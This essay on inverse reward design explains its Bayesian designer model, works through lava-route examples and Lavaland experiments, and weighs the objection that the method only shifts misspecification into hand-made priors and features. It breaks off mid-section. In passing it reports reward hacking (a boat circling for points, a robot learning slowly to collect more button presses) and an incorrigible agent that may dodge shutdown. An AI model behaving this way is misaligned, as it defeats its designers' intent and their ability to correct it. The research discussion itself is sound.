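# Inverse reward design and the objection that it only moves misspecification elsewhere

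## How an agent can treat a written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design (IRD), a designer writes a reward function, which is a rule that scores what an artificial agent does. The agent treats that rule as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method as a remedy for misspecification, meaning a mismatch between something people write into a system and the truth it is meant to represent. The inference needs a list of things to measure, a model of the designer and some starting beliefs. Critics object that people choose these by hand too, so the old mistakes may just reappear in them. Judging this objection requires knowing how the inference uses each input, which takes a little mathematics.

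### Rewards, features and weights

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is after the agent acts, a reward for each state, and a limit on the number of time steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and planning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Following a policy produces a path through the states, called a trajectory and written $\xi$ below.

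Scoring every possible trajectory separately would be hopeless, so designers pick features: measured properties of a state or path, such as the number of steps, or the number of steps on grass. Each feature gets a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum

$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the feature counts of the path and $w$ lists the weights. With a weight of −1 per step and a further −3 per step on grass, a six-step walk with two steps on grass scores −12.

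This approach has considerable advantages. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the planner to a compiler, which turns readable code into machine instructions. Nobody can control the motors of a seven-jointed robot arm directly, but a person can state what should count for or against a movement and leave the rest to the planner.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) complained that the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has very little to offer on where the reward should come from. To study that choice as a problem of its own, they separated the reward an agent receives from the "fitness" by which an outsider judges its life, and searched for the reward that leads to the most fitness. In one experiment, a simulated creature gained fitness for every time step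 it was not hungry, and it could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best one penalised thirst, although thirst was not part of the fitness score. So the best reward to write can differ from what the designer cares about, even when she makes no mistake.

Inverse reward design (IRD) concerns the case where the reward function a designer writes down differs from the one that captures what she wants. The first is the specified reward, often called the proxy reward, and the second is the intended reward, often called the "true" reward. Recent work still assumes this gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the agent's reward as an approximation, on the ground that the true one is too complex to codify exactly. *RDA* (2026) keeps the formulation of Singh and colleagues but starts from an instruction, such as a text or a video, and looks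 for the reward whose learned behaviour best matches that instruction.

### The designer who never thought of lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the failure with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and lawns, so she trains a perception system to tell the two apart and writes a reward that favours speed and discourages walking on grass. Rob behaves well everywhere she tests it. After deployment it encounters lava. The perception system was never trained on lava, so its classification is meaningless. The reward function turns that classification into an arbitrary score, and Rob may well drive straight in. Alice would have penalised lava heavily if she had thought of it.

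*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a more everyday example, in which Alice is building an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function has only a weight of −1 per dollar, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a weight of −5 per stop, the assistant switches to the $7 nonstop flight she prefers, and she considers the job done. Overnight flights hadn't caused a problem, so she gave them no weight, and on the next trip the assistant buys a cheap overnight ticket.

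In both stories, the designer did competent work for the situations she considered. Her reward is good evidence of what she wants in those situations, but nearly worthless as evidence about anything they didn't include. An agent that knew which situations she had in mind could tell which parts of her reward to trust.

### Running the design problem backwards

To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with the forward problem, which they adapt from Singh and colleagues. A reward design problem has four parts:

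- the intended reward, with weights $w^*$;
- the training environment $\tilde M$, the setting in which the designer writes and tests the specified reward;
- the choice set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$, which contains every specified reward she could have written;
- an agent model $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent pursues specified weights $\tilde w$ in that environment.

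The designer's task is to choose the $\tilde w$ whose resulting behaviour scores highest on the intended reward. Inverse reward design (IRD) reverses this problem. The agent has the training environment, the choice set, the agent model and the reward she wrote, and it has to work out which rewards in a space of candidates are plausible as the intended one.

The assumption connecting the two directions is that a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the reward she intends. Hadfield-Menell gave a practical example in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. A company that makes household robots builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well there, so the final reward reflects what worked in the warehouse.

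The designer model states the assumption as a probability:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{v \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(v)\big).$$

Here $w$ is a candidate for the intended weights. $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ is the average feature counts of an agent that pursues $\tilde w$ in the training environment, so $w^\top\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ is the average reward that agent would collect if $w$ were the intended weights. The numbers Alice wrote matter only through the behaviour they produce.

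In the model, the rationality parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the designer picks rewards that work. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, so her choice carries no information. As $\beta$ grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best available reward, and the agent treats the reward she wrote as stronger evidence of what she wants.

Bayes' rule then turns the model around. The agent starts with a prior $P(w)$, its probabilities over intended rewards before it takes the specified reward into account, and ends with a posterior:

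$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

The inference goes wrong without the normalising constant $Z(w)$. Suppose every path in the training environment passes through the start square exactly once, and a candidate reward assigns +10 to that square. This multiplies the numerator by $\exp(10\beta)$, so without $Z$ the agent would conclude that Alice highly values the start square. But it also multiplies every term of $Z(w)$ by the same factor, so the two cancel. The evidence for a candidate therefore depends on how much better Alice's chosen reward does than the others she could have written.

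People interpret each other in much the same way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, a listener infers that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" could have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this comparison, which is a good way to remember why the formula includes the choice set. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the pattern to many kinds of human feedback, including rewards and punishments. Each kind has its own set of options, and the probability of a choice is exponential in reward and normalised over that set.

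The constant also takes the most computation, because each term requires the agent to solve a planning problem and the set of rewards it sums over may be infinite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a finite sample of rewards. The other borrows a constant from inverse reinforcement learning, a related method that infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour, and sums over possible trajectories instead of possible rewards. Under the second approximation, the agent works out how the specified reward would make it behave in training, then proceeds as if it had watched a person demonstrate that behaviour $\beta$ times.

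### Two routes and one lava cell

All this can be checked by hand in a small example. An agent must reach a target and loses 1 unit of reward per step. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, while the long route takes 7 steps and crosses none. The true reward weight for lava is −10. The agent can detect lava but doesn't know this weight, and it assigns a prior probability of one third to each of −10, 0 and +10.

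| Route | Steps | Lava cells | Total if lava is −10 | Total if lava is 0 | Total if lava is +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1 | −14 | −4 | +6 |
| Long | 7 | 0 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

The designer, who never thought of lava, wrote a reward that subtracts 1 per step and leaves the lava weight at 0. An agent that takes this reward literally compares −4 for the short route with −7 for the long one and takes the short route. Under the intended reward, the short route scores −14, which is 7 worse than the long route.

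Now let the agent run IRD, and suppose the training map had no lava on it. Every path on that map has a lava count of zero, whatever reward the agent pursues there. In the designer model the lava weight is always multiplied by that count, so it drops out of the numerator and out of every term in $Z(w)$. All three lava weights therefore give the designer's choice the same probability. Call it $p$. The posterior probability that lava is worth −10 is

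$$\frac{\tfrac13\, p}{\tfrac13\, p + \tfrac13\, p + \tfrac13\, p} = \frac13,$$

and the same goes for 0 and +10. The posterior on the lava weight equals the prior. Lava here is an unseen feature, one the agent can measure but that never varied in the training environment, and the 0 beside it in the specified reward tells the agent nothing.

The same reward of 0 for lava would be strong evidence if the designer had written it for a training map that contained lava. Suppose the two-route map had been the training map and she could choose between only two rewards, one that ignores lava and one that gives it −10. With $\beta$ set to 1, assume the agent always takes the best route under whichever reward it has. It takes the short route if the reward ignores lava and the long one if lava gets −10. If the true value of lava is −10, the model gives her a probability of about 0.0009 of writing the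 reward that ignores it. That probability is about 0.95 if the true value is 0 and nearly 1 if it is +10. After seeing her choose the reward that ignores lava, the agent would put about 0.05% on −10, 49% on 0 and 51% on +10. The agent needs to know which training map the designer used, because the same specified reward leads to quite different conclusions on the two maps.

The agent still needs a way to choose a route using the posterior. With a lava-free training map, the average lava weight is still 0, so an agent that plans for the average takes the short route, as the literal agent did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, in which the agent judges each option by the worst of the rewards it still considers plausible.

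### Two tests in Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a simulated robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, target cells and lava. The intended reward is to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The researchers generated the maps at random, making neighbouring cells more likely to be of the same kind. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. No human designer took part, and in the two proof-of-concept tests the researchers drew the specified reward uniformly at random. They compared a robot that optimised this reward literally with robots that ran IRD, each using one of the shortcuts for the normalising constant, and then planned for the worst case. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

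The test for side effects simplifies Alice's story by giving the robot a separate indicator for each of the four terrain types, including lava. The lava indicator never switches on during training, so every lava weight explains the specified reward equally well, as in the two-route example. The cautious planner therefore steers around the lava.

The other test concerns reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard example is a racing boat in a video game that circles to pick up points and never finishes the race. Points were correlated with winning when the designers chose the reward, but not once the boat began circling. To reproduce this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agree on the training map. On the test map, the sensor used by the specified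 reward reads a lava cell as a target, while the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the specified reward literally heads for the fake target if it is nearer than a real one.

The designer model handles this case for nearly the same reason as the lava case. As long as two indicators always agree, only the sum of their weights affects the reward of any path. A candidate that puts all the weight on one sensor is therefore as likely as one that puts it all on the other or splits it, so the agent cannot tell which sensor Alice meant to trust. Under some of these candidates the fake target is worth no more than grass, so the cautious robot goes to a cell that both sensors classify as a target.

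The IRD robots did better in both tests, avoiding the lava in the side-effects test and going less often to the deceptive cells in the reward-hacking test. The paper shows the differences in a bar chart and gives no figures in the text, but it describes the avoidance as reliable in these simple problems.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their version of worst-case planning after an internal comparison on these same two feature set-ups, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they should. They also did not test a robot that planned cautiously using only the prior, so the tests cannot separate the effect of the inference from the effect of the caution. The mathematics suggests that such a robot would be as cautious about dirt and grass as about lava, and that the inference lets it be less cautious about the terrain Alice tested. The researchers also acknowledge that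 a ready-made lava indicator is unrealistic, and they ran two harder tests without one.

### What people supplied by hand

For the agent to get this far, somebody had to provide all of the following.

- The features. In the side-effects test these were indicators for grass, dirt, target and lava, and in the reward-hacking test they were six readings from two sensors.
- The space of candidate intended rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of the features. In the two-route example there are three candidates, which differ only in the lava weight.
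- The prior over those candidates, such as the one third on each lava weight.
- The training environment, including the fact that this was the environment the designer had in mind.
- The choice set of rewards she could have written.
- The agent model, which stands for what she expected the agent to do with each of them.
- The rest of the designer model: the exponential form, and a value for $\beta$.
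- The planning rule that turns a posterior into a route. The worst-case version also needs a reference point, a state or path that all the candidate rewards value equally, so that the agent can compare their scores.

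## The objection stated premise by premise

The case against inverse reward design (IRD) begins with that list of hand-made inputs. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The inference depends on inputs that people write by hand.
2. Those inputs can be wrong.
3. Errors in them do as much harm as errors in the specified reward.
4. Therefore IRD has merely moved the misspecification.

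*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, an essay on teaching machines which behaviour people consider correct, raises this worry about value learning in general, not just IRD. Value learning is any method by which an agent learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective. Designers use it because they can't write a perfect objective, but they then have to specify how the learning works, and they may face "the same problem one level up".

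### What both sides accept

Few people dispute that the inputs are hand-made and fallible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that IRD cannot do well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the intended reward. If Lavaland stored its terrain as red, green and blue values, for instance, probably no weighted sum of them would capture what Alice wants. They also call their model of the designer simple, because it treats her mistakes as independent and leaves out systematic bias.

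The same is true in neighbouring fields. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, makes the point about Bayesian statistics as a whole. A prior contains infinitely many probability statements, and nobody has time to work them all out.

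These premises show that IRD can fail. For the word "merely" in the conclusion to be justified, IRD must also fail as badly as an agent that takes the specified reward literally.

Some wrong inputs are harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, consider a statistician who estimates a curve assuming that the noise in her data is normally distributed. Under their conditions, her estimate still approaches the right curve when the noise has a different distribution.

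Other errors ruin the result. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes an agent that is uncertain about one parameter of its reward and has a sign error in the formula that uses it. When the parameter is 1, the correct formula values a certain action at −50 and the faulty one values it at +54. The alternative is worth 1, so the agent will take the disastrous action even after a person tells it the parameter's value.

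So whether the premise about equal harm holds probably depends on the input. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a model of a person must be for the inferred reward to be accurate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) defines such a model as robust if it keeps the inferred reward within a set distance of the true one.

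### Three tests for "merely"

Moving a problem can be worthwhile even if nobody solves it. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners*, give the example of a robot learning from a teacher who often fails at the task she is demonstrating. An imperfect detector of failed demonstrations still helps the robot if using it works better than ignoring the failures.

By that standard, replacing one hand-written input with another is an improvement to the extent that it passes three tests:

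- Is the new input easier to get right?
- Do its errors do less harm?
- Are its errors easier to notice?

The record of the training environment does well on ease, because Alice can list the terrains on her test ground much more easily than she can imagine every terrain Rob might meet. How harmful and visible a mistake is depends on whether she omits a terrain or adds one. If she leaves out a terrain that she did test, Rob becomes needlessly wary of it, and she will see him taking odd detours. If she wrongly lists lava as present, Rob treats the missing lava penalty as strong evidence that lava is fine. In the two-route example, this mistake cut the probability of the true weight from a third to about 0.05%, and nobody would notice it until Rob reached lava.

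Together, the tests give a rough formula for the expected harm from an input: the probability that it is wrong, times the probability that nobody notices in time, times the damage that follows. The objection succeeds only if the total expected harm from IRD's inputs is at least as large as the total for a literal agent.

The number of inputs counts against IRD, because several fairly reliable inputs can together be riskier than one unreliable one. But IRD does not introduce all of these inputs. A literal agent also computes its reward from hand-picked features, so the risk of missing a feature exists without IRD.

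Statisticians can estimate the damage directly with what Jewson calls sensitivity analysis. They change an input a little, rerun the inference and see how much the conclusion changes.

### What Bayes' rule does with a wrong model

Some of the damage follows from Bayes' rule alone. The rule multiplies by the prior, so a candidate reward function that starts with zero probability stays at zero no matter what evidence arrives.

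The two-route map shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose again that Alice uses the map for training and can write either a reward that ignores lava or one that gives lava −10. This time she remembers the lava and writes −10, which is what she intends. One agent gives equal prior probability to all three candidate weights: −10, 0 and +10. Another agent's list omits −10, so it starts with probability one half on each of the other two.

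| Candidate lava weight | Probability that Alice writes −10 | Posterior with all three candidates | Posterior with −10 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.9991 | 95.5% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.0474 | 4.5% | 99.995% |
| +10 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% | 0.005% |

The agent with the shorter list becomes almost certain that lava is harmless, because a designer who is indifferent to lava is unlikely to write −10 by mistake, but one who likes lava is far less likely to. It therefore takes the short route through the lava. Worst-case planning doesn't prevent this, since that route scores better under both remaining candidates. An agent that took the penalty literally would have gone round the lava, so in this case IRD with a faulty input does more harm than no IRD.

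The one warning sign is in the middle of the table, which shows that what Alice wrote had only a 4.7% probability even under the better of the two remaining candidates. Bayes' rule divides by the total, so the posterior does not show this poor fit.

With more data the pattern becomes general. Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis $P_w$ is from the true source of the data $P_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

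$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_0}\!\left[\log \frac{p_0(x)}{p_w(x)}\right],$$

which is the average amount, on a log scale, by which the truth predicts the data better than the hypothesis does. In their 2006 paper, Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior gathers around the available hypothesis with the smallest divergence. This is the sense in which it settles on the least bad option.

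An observer can grow more confident as evidence accumulates even if every hypothesis it considers is wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the observer considers only 50% and 90%. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds are about 4 trillion to one in favour of 50%. They are so lopsided because 90% fits the data very badly, and they are not evidence that 50% is correct.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior can also end up confined to a set of several hypotheses without ever converging. Suppose the coin is fair and the observer considers only a 30% and a 70% chance of heads, which are equally wrong. In 10,000 tosses, getting 100 more heads than tails is unremarkable, but it gives odds of more than $10^{36}$ to one for 70%. A later run of tails can produce equally extreme odds for 30%.

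The stated uncertainty is also unreliable. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) describe a model that estimates an average while assuming the wrong spread in the data. If the true standard deviation is three times the assumed one, an interval that should contain the true average 95% of the time contains it about 49% of the time. If the true spread is smaller than assumed, the interval is too wide.

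Even when the hypotheses include a good one, a wrong model can lead the posterior away from it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated points around a flat line at zero. About half had random noise, and the rest lay exactly at the origin. Their model wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. The flat line was the best hypothesis available and had substantial prior probability, but as more data came in, the posterior moved to ever more complicated curves that predicted badly.

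The fix was to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation counts for less. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and at 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. A rate of about 0.4 worked well in one example.

### From predicting behaviour to inferring rewards

A further difficulty is that nobody observes rewards. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, points out that a model can predict the observed data well and still be wrong about the hidden quantity behind it. "Least bad" in the theorems means least bad at predicting evidence, and the reward that predicts the evidence best may be far from the intended one.

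Steinhardt and Evans apply this to inverse reinforcement learning. In their main example, a person has nine days to do a tedious task and finishes on the last. The model used to infer her preferences assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After she has put the task off for six days, the model gives a very high probability that finishing matters less to her than the effort of doing the work. When she does finish, the model can only explain her choices as mostly noise, and the estimate jumps back to about where it started. A model that allows for procrastination never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

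They also describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A theory with the right goal but a small mistake about how the work leads to it can easily predict fewer days correctly. So a slight error in the model can lead to inferring a completely wrong reward.

### When the evidence is a single written reward

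The large-sample theorems assume many observations, but an IRD agent often has just one, the reward Alice wrote. Jewson notes that more data gradually reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally do not correct a bad likelihood. With one observation, errors in both persist. The model is also harder to check. Grünwald and van Ommen choose their learning rate by measuring how well the posterior predicts new data as they arrive, but after a single reward there are no new data to predict.

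One might at least hope that a single observation leaves the agent modest. For unseen features it does, since the posterior there equals the prior. For everything else, the agent's modesty depends on the rationality parameter $\beta$. The approximation that IRD borrows from inverse reinforcement learning makes this explicit:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\exp\!\big(w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\int \exp\!\big(w^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi}\right)^{\!\beta} P(w).$$

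$\beta$ is an exponent on the likelihood, like the learning rate. At $\beta = 1000$, the agent is as confident as it would be after a thousand demonstrations, although Alice made only one decision. A single data point can therefore produce the overconfidence that the large-sample theorems describe if the designer model is wrong. The table above shows that this can happen even at $\beta = 1$ if the rewards are large.

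This suggests setting $\beta$ lower than Alice's skill alone would justify, to hedge against errors in the rest of the model. But the agent then also learns less about dirt and grass, where her reward is reliable. And a candidate with a prior of zero still has a posterior of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

### Taking the reward literally is also a designer model

Defenders of IRD can reasonably reply that the alternative also rests on a model of the designer. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, argues that every algorithm for learning from a teacher relies on an interpretation of the teacher's behaviour, whether or not its author wrote that interpretation down.

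His example is a robot that maximises presses of a "good" button minus presses of a "bad" one. If the teacher is mostly positive and stops pressing once the robot has learned the task, the robot can score more by learning slowly. A designer who regards that as a failure never wanted presses for their own sake and had wrongly assumed something about what they meant.

For written rewards, the literal interpretation is a very simple designer model:

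$$P_{\text{literal}}(\tilde w \mid w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tilde w = w, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Taking the reward literally amounts to assuming that Alice always writes exactly what she intends. Once she writes a reward, the posterior puts 100% on that reward, so no later evidence can correct the posterior. A literal agent has no beliefs about its designer, but whoever deploys it relies on the reward being right in every situation the agent will meet, and so makes the assumption on its behalf.

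Whether IRD weakens this assumption or swaps it for another depends on the part of IRD in question. Its central assumption is weaker. If Alice writes exactly what she intends, and the agent plans well, then her reward also produces the best behaviour available in training. The reverse doesn't hold, because a reward can work perfectly in training and still be wrong about lava. The difference remains even if $\beta$ grows without limit, so that Alice never makes a mistake in training, because the lava-free map still leaves a probability of one third on each lava weight.

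But IRD also needs a prior, a choice set and a record of the training environment, none of which the literal model uses. IRD can therefore misinterpret a designer who satisfies the literal assumption. Suppose Alice thinks of lava, writes −10 for it as a precaution, and then tests Rob on a map without any. The penalty makes no difference to his behaviour in training, so the IRD agent ignores it and leaves a probability of one third on each possible weight. If it plans for the average reward, it walks into lava that she told it to avoid. Here IRD wrongly assumes that she had only the training environment in mind.

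One could combine the two models. With probability $\lambda$ Alice writes exactly what she intends, and otherwise she behaves as IRD assumes:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \lambda\, P_{\text{literal}}(\tilde w \mid w) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{IRD}}(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M).$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is one half and the designer can give lava a weight of −10, 0 or +10 on the lava-free map. If she writes −10, the posterior is two thirds on −10 and one sixth on each of the others. The average lava weight is then −5, so even an agent that plans for the average avoids lava. If she forgets lava and writes 0, the posterior still puts one sixth on −10, so a worst-case planner avoids lava. The combined model handles both cases, but someone has to choose $\lambda$.

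### Where the regress stops

The agent could learn $\lambda$ as well, but someone would then have to specify a prior over $\lambda$. The research agenda *Learning Normativity* describes this regress from specifying values to learning them, then to learning how to learn them, and so on. Each step seems to help but leaves a new specification problem at the next level.

For priors, the tower is flatter than it looks. If an agent gives probability $q_k$ to each of several priors $P_k$, its overall prior is just their average:

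$$P(w) = \sum_k q_k\, P_k(w).$$

A prior over priors is therefore one broader prior. This can help a lot, because a reward that one prior rules out is still possible if another allows it. In the lava table, giving even 1% to a prior that includes −10 would have kept the true reward possible. But a reward that every prior on the list rules out still has probability zero, however many levels the designer adds.

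An extra level can also fail by repeating the mistake of the level below. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the learning rate by a standard Bayesian method, it came out too high to fix the problem. Their own method worked because it evaluated the posterior by its predictions as the data came in. Going up a level seems to help only when it brings in new evidence or a different standard of success.

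*Learning Normativity* proposes a single learner that learns at all levels at once and carries lessons from one level to another. The proposal still needs a starting point. It relies on rules of thumb such as Occam's razor (the preference for simpler hypotheses) and requires a system that begins by interpreting people's feedback benignly.

The regress has to stop at some assumption, but this counts against inverse reward design only if some alternative can avoid it, and none can. An agent that takes its reward literally stops at the first step, by assuming the reward is correct. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* accepts that designers cannot avoid all assumptions, but argues that a fixed objective is an especially bad place to make them. People mean an objective as a rough indication of where good outcomes lie, and the machine optimises it as if it described those outcomes exactly.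 The assumption at which the regress stops should therefore be judged by whether it is easier to get right than the reward, does less harm when it is wrong, and makes errors easier to notice.

Carey suggests stopping at something very small, a hard-coded shutdown module. In his example, the formula has the sign error 10% of the time, and the parameter equals 1 in half of cases. An agent that decides whether to obey a shutdown command therefore loses 50 units in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the most it could ever earn. If engineers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can achieve an average of +0.9 despite the faulty formula. This guarantee fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the command works, so the design also rests on an assumption. But engineers have a much better chance of verifying one small module than an entire prior over human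 wants.

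## Rewards that depend on something the agent cannot represent

Features are first on the list of hand-made inputs, and a mistake in them can be impossible to repair later. How serious the mistake is depends on whether the agent lacks evidence about lava or cannot tell lava from dirt, two situations that people often confuse.

In the two-route example, the agent could detect lava but had no evidence about its weight in the reward function. IRD left the agent uncertain about this unseen feature, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intended. An unrepresented feature is a property that matters to the designer but that no reward function in the agent's hypothesis space can express, so IRD cannot make the agent uncertain about it.

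### Lava that registers as dirt

Suppose Rob's perception system registers lava as dirt. The routes and the true lava weight of −10 are unchanged, and Rob still considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. But he now counts no lava cells on either route.

| Route | Steps | Lava cells counted | Score if lava is −10 | Score if lava is 0 | Score if lava is +10 | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
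| Short | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −14 |
| Long | 7 | 0 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

Every candidate reward function gives the short route −4 and the long one −7. The short route's worst case is therefore −4, so even a planner that maximizes worst-case reward takes it, walks into the lava, and actually receives −14.

The general reason is simple. Let $\xi$ be the short route and $\xi'$ an imaginary four-step route over plain dirt. The agent's measurements of the two are identical, so

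$$\phi(\xi) = \phi(\xi') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w^\top\phi(\xi) = w^\top\phi(\xi') \ \text{ for every } w.$$

No prior, value of $\beta$ or amount of evidence about Alice can separate them. Replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function doesn't help either. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a finite feature set as a truncation of the space of possible rewards, and points out that the restriction remains even if a neural network combines the features.

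A literal agent would cross the lava too, so IRD hasn't moved this error from anywhere. It just fails to fix it.

Some recent methods that seem to solve this problem deal only with features the agent can already measure. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary a lot across a person's demonstrations, assuming she probably wasn't paying attention to them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this kind of diagnosis to set a flat prior on the weights of the neglected features. The robot then asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in those features. In simulation, this prior beat the standard approach by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

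Both methods start from a given set of features. If distance to the person isn't in the set, the robot cannot ask about it. Merker and colleagues also have a language model judge which features are irrelevant to the task, and push those features' weights towards zero. If the language model is wrong, a feature that the robot measures well may have almost no influence on its behaviour.

### Lavaland without a lava indicator

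The two harder tests in Lavaland look like tests of an unrepresented feature, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues removed the lava indicator. For each cell, the robot saw 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depended on the terrain type, but it never saw the type itself. The imagined designer valued target cells at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist.

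The researchers wrote the specified reward in two ways:

- **On raw observations.** They sampled 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells and fitted a linear regression that predicted the reward from the 50 numbers.
- **On classifier outputs.** They built a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the three rewards to the labels.

As in the simpler tests, the test maps were 5% lava and robots were scored on how often they touched it. When rewards were defined on raw observations, the results were about as good as before, and the IRD robots avoided lava although nobody had told them it existed. When rewards were defined on classifier outputs, all the methods did much worse.

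A little algebra explains the success. Ignoring the noise, a lava cell is worth $w^\top \mu_{\text{lava}}$, where $\mu_{\text{lava}}$ is the average observation on lava. Split that average into two parts:

$$\mu_{\text{lava}} = a + b,$$

where $a$ is a combination of the averages for dirt, grass and target, and $b$ is whatever no such combination can reproduce. The training map gives evidence about $w^\top a$, because it contains those terrains. It gives none about $w^\top b$, which is as uncertain as the lava weight was in the two-route example. With 50 numbers and only three familiar terrains, there is plenty of room for $b$ to be large.

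So lava in this experiment was still an unseen feature. The experiment shows that IRD can make a robot avoid lava without anyone having to name it, which is an advance on the tests with indicators. But the robot's instruments must respond differently to lava than to any mixture of familiar terrains. The researchers gave lava its own distribution of observations. If they had given it the same distribution as dirt, every candidate reward function would have assigned the two the same value, and the robots would have walked into the lava.

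The classifier version was harder for the literal robot because the classifier had to give each lava cell a label. A test map has several lava cells, so there was a fairly good chance that the classifier would label at least one as a target, and the robot would then head for it.

Another problem for the IRD robots was that they still reasoned about weighted sums of the 50 numbers, while the behaviour they had to explain came from planning with the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of those numbers. The robots had to find a weighted sum that roughly reproduced this behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that finding the weighted sum is considerably easier when the specified reward is itself a weighted sum of the raw observations.

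### Terrain stored as colours

A robot may be able to tell lava from everything else and still have no candidate reward that values it correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the restriction to linear rewards a key limitation for this reason. In their example, which stores terrain as red, green and blue values, the limitation is even more severe than they suggest.

In their pictures of Lavaland, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, pure yellow is full red plus full green. If the features are the three colour values, every set of weights must therefore satisfy

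$$r(\text{target}) = r(\text{lava}) + r(\text{grass}).$$

With the target at +1 and grass at −0.2, lava has to be worth +1.2. Any candidate that gives grass a negative value must value lava above the target. Worst-case planning therefore gives no protection if all the plausible candidates give grass a negative value, because lava is then worth more than the target under every one of them. In the earlier equation, $b$ is zero because red is a combination of colours that the robot already knows.

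If the reward could depend on more complicated combinations of the colours, it could penalise lava. But each added combination needs its own weight, and the agent would have to infer all the weights from the one reward Alice wrote.

### What an omitted attribute can cost

The loss in the two-route example is only 7 units, but losses can be far larger if a capable agent keeps optimising for a long time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world with $L$ attributes that a person cares about. Her utility $U$ rises with every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. She gives a robot a reward that depends on only $J < L$ of them, and the robot keeps increasing that reward for as long as it can.

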